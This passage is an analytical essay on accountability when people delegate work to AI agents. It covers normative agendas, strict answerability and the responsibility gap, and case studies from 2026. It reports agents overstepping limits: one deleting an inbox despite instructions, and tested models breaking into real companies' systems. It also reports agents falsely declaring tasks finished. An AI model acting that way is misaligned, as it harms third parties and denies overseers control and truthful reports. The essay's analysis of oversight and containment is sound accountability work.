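She could instead look at the totals each Friday. Suppose that 50 people ask for meetings in one week, 10 of them students, and that the agent turns down 8 of the students and 12 of the others. Each refusal makes sense by itself, because students often ask at short notice for times that collaborators or journalists have already booked. The overall refusal rate of 40% looks unremarkable. She would need a breakdown by sender to see that the agent refused 80% of the students and 30% of everyone else. By Friday, a student may already have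 missed a deadline. Even with the breakdown, she can't tell whether anything is wrong unless she has decided how much priority her students should have.

Confidential work raises the same difficulty. The agent might forward an unpublished manuscript to six people, each of whom asked for it and works in the field. The researcher might have approved any one of these messages, but not sending the manuscript to all six people.

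Baum and colleagues explain both failures by distinguishing proximal reasons, which bear on a single action, from distal reasons, such as plans and values, which bear on a whole course of action. A self-driving car can brake and merge well and still ignore its driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the agent can have a good reason for every refusal and still neglect the researcher's commitment to her students.

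### Rules set in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that the researcher write down what matters before the agent starts work. They call this document a "normative agenda", and it has four kinds of content:

- *Purposes:* what the agent is for, and which purpose comes first when two conflict.
- *Limits:* what it may not do, such as sending unpublished work outside the group.
- *Considerations:* what it should weigh when no rule settles the matter, such as her commitment to mentoring.
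- *Escalation conditions:* when it must hand a decision to her, for example because it is uncertain or has refused several students in a row.

The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards, the researcher reads the records of what it did and why, and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues expect the first version to be incomplete. The researcher may discover a commitment she took for granted and never wrote down, or a conflict she hasn't resolved, such as a student needing urgent help on the day a funder expects a report.

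Managers have long worked similarly, setting goals beforehand and assessing results afterwards. But a human secretary picks up a lot from colleagues, and the researcher can ask him whether he understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues think she can't rely on either with an AI agent, so she has to spell out much of what a secretary would learn on the job.

Inspecting the records, like reviewing totals, happens after the agent has acted. If she forgets to mention students in the agenda, finding this out on Friday does not help the student who needed her on Wednesday. Unlike someone who only reads totals, she has told the agent beforehand what to protect and when to stop and ask. She can also test the agenda in simulated runs before the agent handles real messages. These steps should prevent some harm, but not all of it.

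An agent may also fail to follow its instructions. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting her inbox. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. She had first tried the agent on a small "toy" email list, and her full inbox was too large for the safeguard she had used there. Yue called this a "rookie mistake". If an agent did not follow a properly written instruction, Baum and colleagues would also want an answer from the provider.

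Baum and colleagues cite a study of working agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting tasks as finished when they were not. They conclude that if people cannot yet oversee high-risk agents in the way the proposal requires, people should postpone using them.

### Does this discharge her duty?

According to Baum and colleagues, a person who oversees an agent in this way is thereby discharging her forward-looking duty. Their argument has three premises:

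1. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation, which comes with a role, to guard against the harms that one's activities may cause to others.
2. The agenda sets out what the researcher's roles require her to protect, so this kind of oversight is also grounded in her roles.
3. When the activity is using an AI agent, guarding against those harms *consists in* writing and maintaining the agenda. She does not have to do anything further.

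The argument depends most on its third premise. The first two show only that the duty and the agenda have the same source, which doesn't make fulfilling one the same as fulfilling the other. For example, a motorist's duties to drive carefully and to carry insurance both come from driving, but buying insurance doesn't fulfill the duty to drive carefully.

Baum and colleagues qualify the third premise in two ways. First, the oversight has to be genuine, so the agent must respond to the agenda and the researcher must inspect and revise. If she cannot make the agent overseeable, she is obliged not to use it. Second, the premise covers only what she owes in her own role, because the company that supplies the agent has its own duties.

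These qualifications make the premise easier to accept but also less informative. If a critic says that the researcher should have answered an escalated message promptly, or switched the agent off, Baum and colleagues can reply that genuine oversight already includes this. They could say the same about many other requirements. The researcher can then learn from the premise that she has done enough if she has overseen the agent properly, but not how much inspection is enough.

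She also owes her students more than protection from harm. She has to meet them and comment on their work, which even a perfect agenda cannot do for her. This is not a counterexample to the argument, which concerns only the duty to guard against harm, but it limits what she can claim to have discharged. She can arrange for a manuscript to be kept confidential, but she has to supervise her students herself.

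She also has to discharge the duty repeatedly, like the citizens Collins and Lawford-Smith describe. If she stops reading the records in March, she has discharged it only until then.

### Answering for harm without fault

Baum and colleagues also claim that the researcher remains answerable when the agent causes a harm that she was responsible for guarding against, even if she did everything right. They call this "strict moral answerability", which Maximilian Kiener, one of the four, developed in earlier work. Kiener writes in *AI and Responsibility* that a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

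Kiener takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver who has taken every reasonable care runs over a child through bad luck. It would still be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks they are entitled to hear from the driver what happened and that he took care, and to have him acknowledge his part in it. Strict legal liability also requires no fault, but evidence of care makes no difference to it, whereas the driver can use such evidence to show that he does not deserve blame.

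The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the driver has no decision to reconsider. He also argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, which the driver lacked when the child appeared. Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier opportunity, when he could take precautions against such accidents, and that taking precautions is a way of responding to those reasons.

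This reply explains how the driver could be answerable, but not why he owes the parents anything. Kiener's reason is that the driver would show disrespect by shrugging the death off. Kiener presents strict answerability as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, not as conclusively proved. Most people would expect more from the driver than the sympathy and information that a bystander who saw the accident could offer, which counts against the objection that he owes the parents only those two things.

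The researcher can be in the driver's position. Suppose she barred her agent from sending unpublished work outside the group, tested this rule and read the records every week. A confidential draft then gets out because the agent attached the group's shared folder to a meeting invitation, which nobody had thought of. She has discharged her duty to guard against leaks, since she did everything it required. If the collaborator whose draft it was asks what happened, she still owes a reply, because the harm gave her a further obligation to answer for it. Adams's building contractor was in a similar position, but he had promised a result, whereas the researcher may not have promised anyone a faultless agent.

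### The manuscript and the student

The explanation that the researcher owes may or may not clear her. A *justification* shows that nothing was wrong with what she did. An *excuse* admits that something was wrong but shows that it would be unfair to blame her. If she has neither, she is open to blame. Baum and colleagues discuss an agent that sends a manuscript to the wrong correspondent, and one whose refusals cut a student off from supervision. The researcher might be in any of these positions:

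| | The manuscript | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | She tells the collaborator what limits she set and why | She tells the student how the agent ranked requests for her time |
| Justifying | The collaborator had agreed that people in the recipient's position could read it | The other commitments were more urgent, so the agent ranked them correctly |
| Excusing | She should have barred this recipient, but could not have known that he had joined a rival group | She should have given supervision its own rule, but could not reasonably have foreseen the problem |
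| Open to blame | She never looked at where the agent sent manuscripts | She saw the refusals in the records and did nothing |

She might also be able to show that the agent did not cause the harm, or that her role didn't require her to guard against it. If she has no defence, she may still owe an acknowledgement or an apology.

The student is entitled to an answer, even if the researcher cannot work out why the agent refused the requests and has to admit that she doesn't know. But the student may not realise that there is anything to ask about, because after several polite refusals she may conclude that her supervisor has lost interest. Baum and colleagues accept that people can contest an agent's actions only if they have recognised standing and the resources to do so. Here, the researcher may need to raise the matter first, because only she has the records.

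She also cannot leave the agent to answer for what it does. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) reports that when Yue complained, OpenClaw apologised and promised that it would not happen again. A person who apologises accepts responsibility, and other people can hold her to her promise, but it is doubtful that either is true of an agent. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who calls it "accountability laundering" when companies blame a failure on the algorithm. On the view of Baum and colleagues, an individual user cannot shift the blame that way either.

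### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that in some cases nobody can properly be held responsible for what an AI system does, because nobody had the control or knowledge that responsibility requires. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for such cases in 2004.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias says that when an ordinary machine works as its manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for what it does, since she can learn from the manual what to expect. If it doesn't work as specified, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning while in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer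 could neither predict nor prevent the delay. Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that nobody had enough control over the lift to be responsible for the delay.

The same argument applies to the researcher. She neither decided to send the manuscript nor knew that the agent would, and the company that built the agent had never heard of her collaborator. Matthias argues against having a person check everything the machine does. His example is a program that diagnoses cancer where no specialist is available. If every machine could have its own expert, he says, nobody would need the machine. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that the gap still had no accepted solution.

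Baum and colleagues claim that strict answerability closes the responsibility gap. The researcher gives up control over particular messages when she delegates to an agent, so a theory that makes responsibility depend on such control will always leave a gap. They ask whether her agenda was adequate to her role and whether her inspections matched the risks. If both were, she answers for any harm the agent causes but is not to blame. If she was careless, she may be to blame in the ordinary way. If the agent failed to follow a sound agenda, the provider has to answer.

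A defender of the responsibility gap would be only partly right to object that they have changed the subject from blame to explanation. For Matthias, being responsible means either that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a proper target of attitudes such as resentment. He thinks both require control. Kiener denies that the first does, since the lorry driver owes an explanation for something he could not control.

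However, they do not close the gap in blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, and treat culpability separately from moral accountability. Baum and colleagues claim to close only the accountability gap. Kiener argues that anyone who still sees a problem must explain why people need someone to blame once they can demand answers. This is a good reply when everybody was careful, as with the draft in the shared folder, because then nobody is to blame. But the collaborator may need compensation as well as an explanation, and strict answerability doesn't determine who should pay.

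Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, defend the gap mathematically. They model groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and set four conditions for assigning responsibility to individuals:

- only those who helped cause an outcome are responsible for it;
- nobody is responsible beyond what they could foresee;
- at least one individual has more than a trivial share;
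- the shares account for the whole outcome.

They prove that, in their model, no assignment can meet all four conditions once the agents are sufficiently autonomous. More oversight or auditing does not help unless the agents become less autonomous. This does not refute strict answerability, because Baum and colleagues reject the second condition. Baum and colleagues also deny that responsibility comes in shares of a fixed total, so the researcher and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same leak. The theorem is more useful as a list of what one must give up to avoid the gap, and limiting responsibility to what people can foresee is not easy to give up.

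Kiener accepts that his view creates the opposite problem, an "abundance" of responsibility, in which the engineers, testers, regulators and users who contributed to a harm may all be answerable. Questioning everyone is impractical, but choosing only a few seems arbitrary. Baum and colleagues regard this as a manageable problem about whom to ask first. With the manuscript, the collaborator would naturally start with the researcher, whom he knows and who chose to use the agent, and she would then question the provider. She may find this difficult because, as *No One to Blame* describes, companies use disclaimers and terms of service to redirect accountability to users.

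### Moral luck

Suppose two researchers write the same agenda and inspect their agents' work equally carefully. One receives an unusual request that the agenda does not cover, and her agent gives away a manuscript. The other never receives such a request. People may judge the two women differently because of something neither controlled, which is an example of what philosophers call *moral luck*.

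Baum and colleagues do not claim to remove moral luck. On their account, the researcher's luck now lies in whether her agenda covers the cases that come up, rather than in whether the agent happens to act well on a particular occasion. They say not every omission from the agenda is a fault, because a person who could not reasonably have foreseen a case has an excuse. They also say she is answerable whether or not things turn out well.

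This last claim is hard to reconcile with Kiener's condition, which requires that a harm has occurred. The lucky researcher can explain her agenda if someone asks, but she has no leaked manuscript to answer for. So luck still affects who has to answer for a harm. This seems tolerable, because the unlucky researcher faces an awkward conversation but deserves no more blame than the lucky one. She also chose to use an agent for her own convenience, and it is fairer for her to bear this burden than for her collaborator to go without an explanation.

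### Oversight as mere show

A written agenda and a file of inspection reports can create an illusion of control. A university might require every agent's user to sign an agenda and submit a weekly report, then never read any of them. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre". They admit that their proposal can help people recognise it but cannot prevent it.

By their definition, an agent follows an agenda only if a different agenda would make it act differently. The researcher could test this by changing a limit in a trial run and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it still forwards manuscripts after she has forbidden this, the document is not controlling the agent. Inspection is harder to test, since a month without revisions could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody looked.

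A researcher who reviews her agent's work only as a formality has not discharged her duty and is still answerable for any harm. But proper oversight takes time, and Baum and colleagues expect it to fail if she has no support. An employer who gives her an agent and twice the correspondence, but no time to inspect the agent's work, shares the blame for what she misses. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, and filing reports would not make her oversight effective.

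### If another model does the inspecting

At 40 items an hour, the agent handles 1,600 in a 40-hour week. Spending 30 seconds reading each item's record would take the researcher more than 13 hours. She might want a second model to read the records and report to her. Baum and colleagues allow her to use tools for inspection, but they do not discuss handing over the inspection itself, and they exclude systems in which several agents negotiate.

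They describe inspection as the way she learns from experience, which makes it harder to delegate than an ordinary check. Part of the work is comparing what the agent did with the agenda. A second model might do this better than she would, for instance by listing every manuscript that went outside the group. The rest is finding out what the agenda left out. If she never wrote that students matter, a model that checks only for violations will report no problems when the agent turns students away.

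A more capable model might detect that the agent refuses students far more often than other people, and prompt her to consider whether this is acceptable. Her answer should reflect more than her preference, because her role commits her to supervising students. A colleague might see this more clearly than she does, but she is the one who has to accept or reject the pattern and change the agenda. It seems reasonable for her to delegate the search for such patterns and keep this judgement for herself.

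Her judgement then depends on what the search finds. If both models treat students' messages as unimportant, she may never learn of the problem. Adding a third model would only lead to the same regress of checkers as in code review. She would do better to read a random sample of the records herself and to ask her students, who know things the records may not show, whether they are getting the help they need.

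She might also let the second model revise the agenda. Goodin would permit this if the researcher had good reason to trust the whole arrangement and kept checking that it worked. Baum and colleagues probably would not, because she would no longer be learning from the records or deciding what the agent should protect. Goodin's view seems better for preventing leaks, where the result is what matters and she can say in advance what would count as a failure. It is less convincing for mentoring, because she may not know what she has left out until she sees how the agent treats her students. However good the arrangement is, a student who loses the researcher's supervision can still ask her why. Replying that the second model found no problems excuses her only if she had good reason to believe it would have found them.

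## AI developers that hired outside firms to test their models

The researcher set up her agent herself, so a student with a complaint knows whom to ask. When an AI developer tests a new model, one company may write the model's instructions while another builds the test, and each may think the other is watching. For example, developers test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by telling it to break into the network of an invented company, and they often hire a specialist firm to build that network.

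In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had gained access to real organisations' systems during external tests. All four had used Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet.

### Four developers and one contractor

Irregular built the environments for Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic wrote the prompts, which told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew this was false. Anthropic began searching its records and stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI reported a separate break-in during one of its own tests. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 test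 runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the organisations affected. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. They then made their announcements separately. The three that follow differ most in what they say about responsibility:

| Developer | Made public | How it found out | What it said | What it did next |
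|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Searched its own records | There was a misunderstanding with Irregular, but Anthropic would make the fixes as if it alone were responsible | Paused outside cybersecurity tests and wrote rules for the firms that run them |
| Meta | 5 August | Irregular told it | Irregular had misconfigured the test | Began an investigation |
| Google | 18 September | Accounts differ | The model had stopped by itself, so Google did not have to tell the public | Worked with Irregular on changes to Irregular's testing |

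Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's spokesman blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that Meta also promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts". OpenAI had disclosed its own incident in an Irregular test the day before.

Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* states that Irregular informed Google at the end of July. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google said it detected the incidents in July. Both accounts may be true if Google searched its records after Irregular warned it. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the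 incidents publicly only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them, although Google said it had notified the authorities.

The companies also disagree about how much went wrong. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, the contractor Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic had described three incidents in three different scenarios. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It had used AI agents for that search and left out records that it didn't realise came from tests with internet access. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

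One wrongly configured scenario could be an isolated slip, but the same fault in several scenarios over several months would suggest that nobody was routinely checking the connection. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents.

### What the developers handed over

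The developers had good reasons to use an outside firm. Anthropic says its partners assess its models independently and offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone. A developer that tests its own product also has a motive to find it safe. Irregular was therefore probably better placed to build the tests. Building a test environment includes making sure it is sealed when it is supposed to be, so the builder is the obvious company to blame if the seal fails.

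But suppose Irregular had gone out of business halfway through a series of tests. The developers would have had to stop the tests or find someone else to contain their models. By the test from the newsletter example, they had delegated containment to Irregular but still had to make sure it happened.

The developers also had to choose a competent firm. Irregular worked for several leading developers, which gave each of them some reason to trust it. But its client list is weaker evidence of competence than it seems if each client assumed that the others had examined Irregular's methods closely.

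The word "misunderstanding" suggests that the two companies had not agreed on what the test should be. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, so a customer could not assume that every environment was sealed. Somebody had to check the prompt's description of the network against its actual setup. Irregular controlled the network and Anthropic wrote the prompt, so either could have asked the other. Testing the connection before the first run would also have exposed the mismatch.

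### Who was watching

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had records of what its models did but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of those records, after the tests had finished. Earlier that year, it had reassigned about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and expanded its monitoring of AI agents inside the company. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

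As with the audit of code reviews, a small sample would probably have missed the problem. The three incidents that Anthropic first reported involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and a random 5% sample would have had about a 74% chance of missing all six. Irregular similarly says in its defence that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

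This explains why nobody noticed the models' behaviour, but it is a weaker excuse for missing the open connection. The connection was presumably there in every run of an affected test, including the thousands in which the model never used it, so checking the network during any of those runs could have revealed it.

Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a letter whether anyone had collected the network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident went undetected for even longer. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have met even Goodin's requirement of occasional checks if neither it nor Irregular had clearly taken responsibility for reviewing the logs.

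Meta's statement leaves the same question open. Irregular may well have misconfigured the test, but that doesn't show what Meta did to make sure it was configured correctly.

### Telling the people affected

The organisations the models broke into had not agreed to take part in a test. Like the library in Brandt's example, they were not bound by any arrangement between a developer and its contractor. They needed to know what had happened so they could secure their systems, and at least two of them could not have found out on their own in time.

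A duty to warn the affected organisations is a responsibility for a result, so it does not matter to them which company warns them. Anthropic contacted the organisations itself. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that "we ensured the three entities were made aware", according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. If Irregular had already warned them, Google would not have needed to, but it would still have had to check whether Irregular had done so.

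It is less clear whether a developer must also tell the public. Google argued that its safety mechanisms had worked, since the model stopped in all three cases. This reflects well on the model, but it is a poor reason for silence, because the model had already entered other companies' systems and the fault lay in a service that competitors were also using. In early August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected other customers. It had affected Google, but the public did not learn this until six weeks later.

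An organisation seeking compensation might struggle to know whom to sue. In English law, a business that had never dealt with the developer could hardly rely on the non-delegable duty that helped Annie Woodland, because the business was never in the developer's care. It would do better to argue that the developer was itself careless, for example in how it monitored the tests.

### The contractor's side

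In Irregular's defence, it typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, each involving thousands of simulations. If the developers set those deadlines to suit their release dates, they share responsibility for the haste. The logs were also hard to monitor, because a model carrying out a cybersecurity test as instructed looks like an attacker, and ordinary security software would flag almost everything it did.

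The models had also gone beyond their instructions. In the scenario Irregular describes, it had given them the addresses of the simulated targets, and in the vast majority of runs they stayed inside the simulation. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the set-up was more at fault than the model's own tendencies. In September, after further experiments, it withdrew this view and concluded that its models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. It still believes that sealed environments would have prevented the incidents. Irregular could be responsible for sealing the environments, but only the developers had trained the models, so Constantin's reading that this was substantially one supplier's problem leaves out part of the developers' responsibility.

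Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, criticized Irregular's monitoring, telling The Record that distinguishing harmless activity from harmful activity was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". He seems right, because a firm that sells realistic cyberattack tests should expect them to be difficult to supervise. If 72 hours was too short to do the work safely, Irregular could have said so or turned it down.

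Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, was more direct in November, when he said that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He blamed the incidents on human error and time pressure, and said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day. This makes the mistake seem more ordinary, but also easier to prevent.

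Irregular says that it now reviews more of the models' behaviour by hand and has created a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree each test's set-up with the customer in writing. Anthropic, for its part, has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices:

- seal the environment from the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
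- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins;
- state in every prompt what the model may and may not access;
- monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

These rules make it much clearer what Anthropic is delegating. They also hand most of the checking back to the outside firm, so they will help only if Anthropic checks whether its partners follow them. In July it had promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its suppliers, and it has to do that work itself.

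SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that contracts for outside AI testing usually cover the engagement but neglect the contractor's infrastructure, on which the customer depends. It suggests keeping a record of each test, much as companies record which version of a program they were running and who approved it. A contractor that discovered a fault three months later could then tell each customer whether the fault had affected its tests. With such records, Anthropic might not have needed two searches to find the incident from January.

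### When the law moves a duty to another company

A contract between a developer and a tester can settle who does the work and who pays the other if something goes wrong. Moving a legal duty usually takes more than that. Article 25 of the EU AI Act provides for a genuine transfer, in Brandt's sense, in three cases. Another company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, and takes on the provider's duties, if it:

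- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

For example, a recruitment company might turn a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants. The recruitment company, not the chatbot's developer, is then the provider of the ranking tool. The provider's duties do not return to the developer if the recruitment company neglects them.

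The developer must still cooperate closely with the new provider, supply the necessary information and give the technical access and help that the new provider can reasonably expect. Without this, the recruitment company might be unable to show that its tool meets the Act's requirements, since it did not build the underlying system. The developer does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one.

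The legislature has the same kind of authority here that the student government had over the newsletter. Article 25 also moves the duty to the company that now controls the system's purpose. Hiring a firm to test a model is not one of the three cases. Irregular did not sell the models under its own name or change their purpose, and the developers would still decide whether to release them.

### Certification as a defence

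A law could leave the duty with developers but reduce their risk in neglecting it. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, concerns outside verification of AI. An early version from 2025 would have let private bodies approved by the state's Attorney General certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Only the signed text, not the 2025 version, can protect a developer.

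How much a certificate helps a developer in court depends on the statute's wording. Under the strongest rule, a certificate defeats the claim even if the injured person could prove that the developer was careless. Under a weaker rule, the court would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. If the statute gives certification no special effect, the developer can normally still offer the certificate as evidence of care, and the court decides how much weight to give it.

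Supporters of a strong legal defence for certified developers can argue that lawsuits are a slow and uncertain way to make AI safe. A court considers a model after someone has been hurt, and judges and juries are rarely experts. A specialist body could examine the model before release and tell the developer what to improve. Where certification is voluntary, protection from lawsuits also gives developers a reason to seek it. A developer that pays for a demanding inspection and passes might fairly complain if a jury later applied a stricter standard that nobody had told it about.

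The main objection is that a protected developer has less reason to take care of its own accord. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and reduces the chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%. It prevents $2 million of expected harm, so a developer that would have to pay for the whole accident has a financial reason to take it. If a certificate limits the developer's share to a fifth, the precaution saves it only $400,000, and it is cheaper to do without. The people who might be hurt bear the rest of the risk, though they had no say in the matter. (A developer may still take the precaution to protect its reputation, or because it is the right thing to do.)

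Defenders of certification can reply that the certifier should require the precaution. That works for precautions the certifier knows about and can check, but less well for a network connection that someone sets up again for each test. A certifier could confirm in January that a developer has good rules for its contractors and not know in May that a contractor has left a connection open. Only the companies running the test can deal with that, so they need a reason to keep checking after the certificate is issued.

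Certifiers may also depend on the companies they inspect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has reviewed Anthropic's work several times, with varying terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

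Giving an evaluator more access does not necessarily let outsiders verify its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. This seems a reasonable compromise for a published assessment, which does not affect anyone's right to sue. The compromise would be much harder to accept if a similar document could defeat an injured person's claim, because that person could not examine the evidence behind it.

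Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. A duty to have an audit adds to a developer's other duties, and passing the audit doesn't necessarily satisfy them. Similarly, a motorist whose car passed inspection in March is still at fault for driving on a bald tyre in November.

The case for giving certification some legal weight is strongest when the certifier is independent, examined what later went wrong, and told the developer it was adequate. A developer that relied on that assessment in good faith has a strong claim to have taken reasonable care. It should lose that protection if it withheld information, changed the system afterwards, or learned of a fault and did nothing. A presumption of reasonable care that the injured person can rebut would allow for these exceptions, whereas a complete defence would protect careless developers too.
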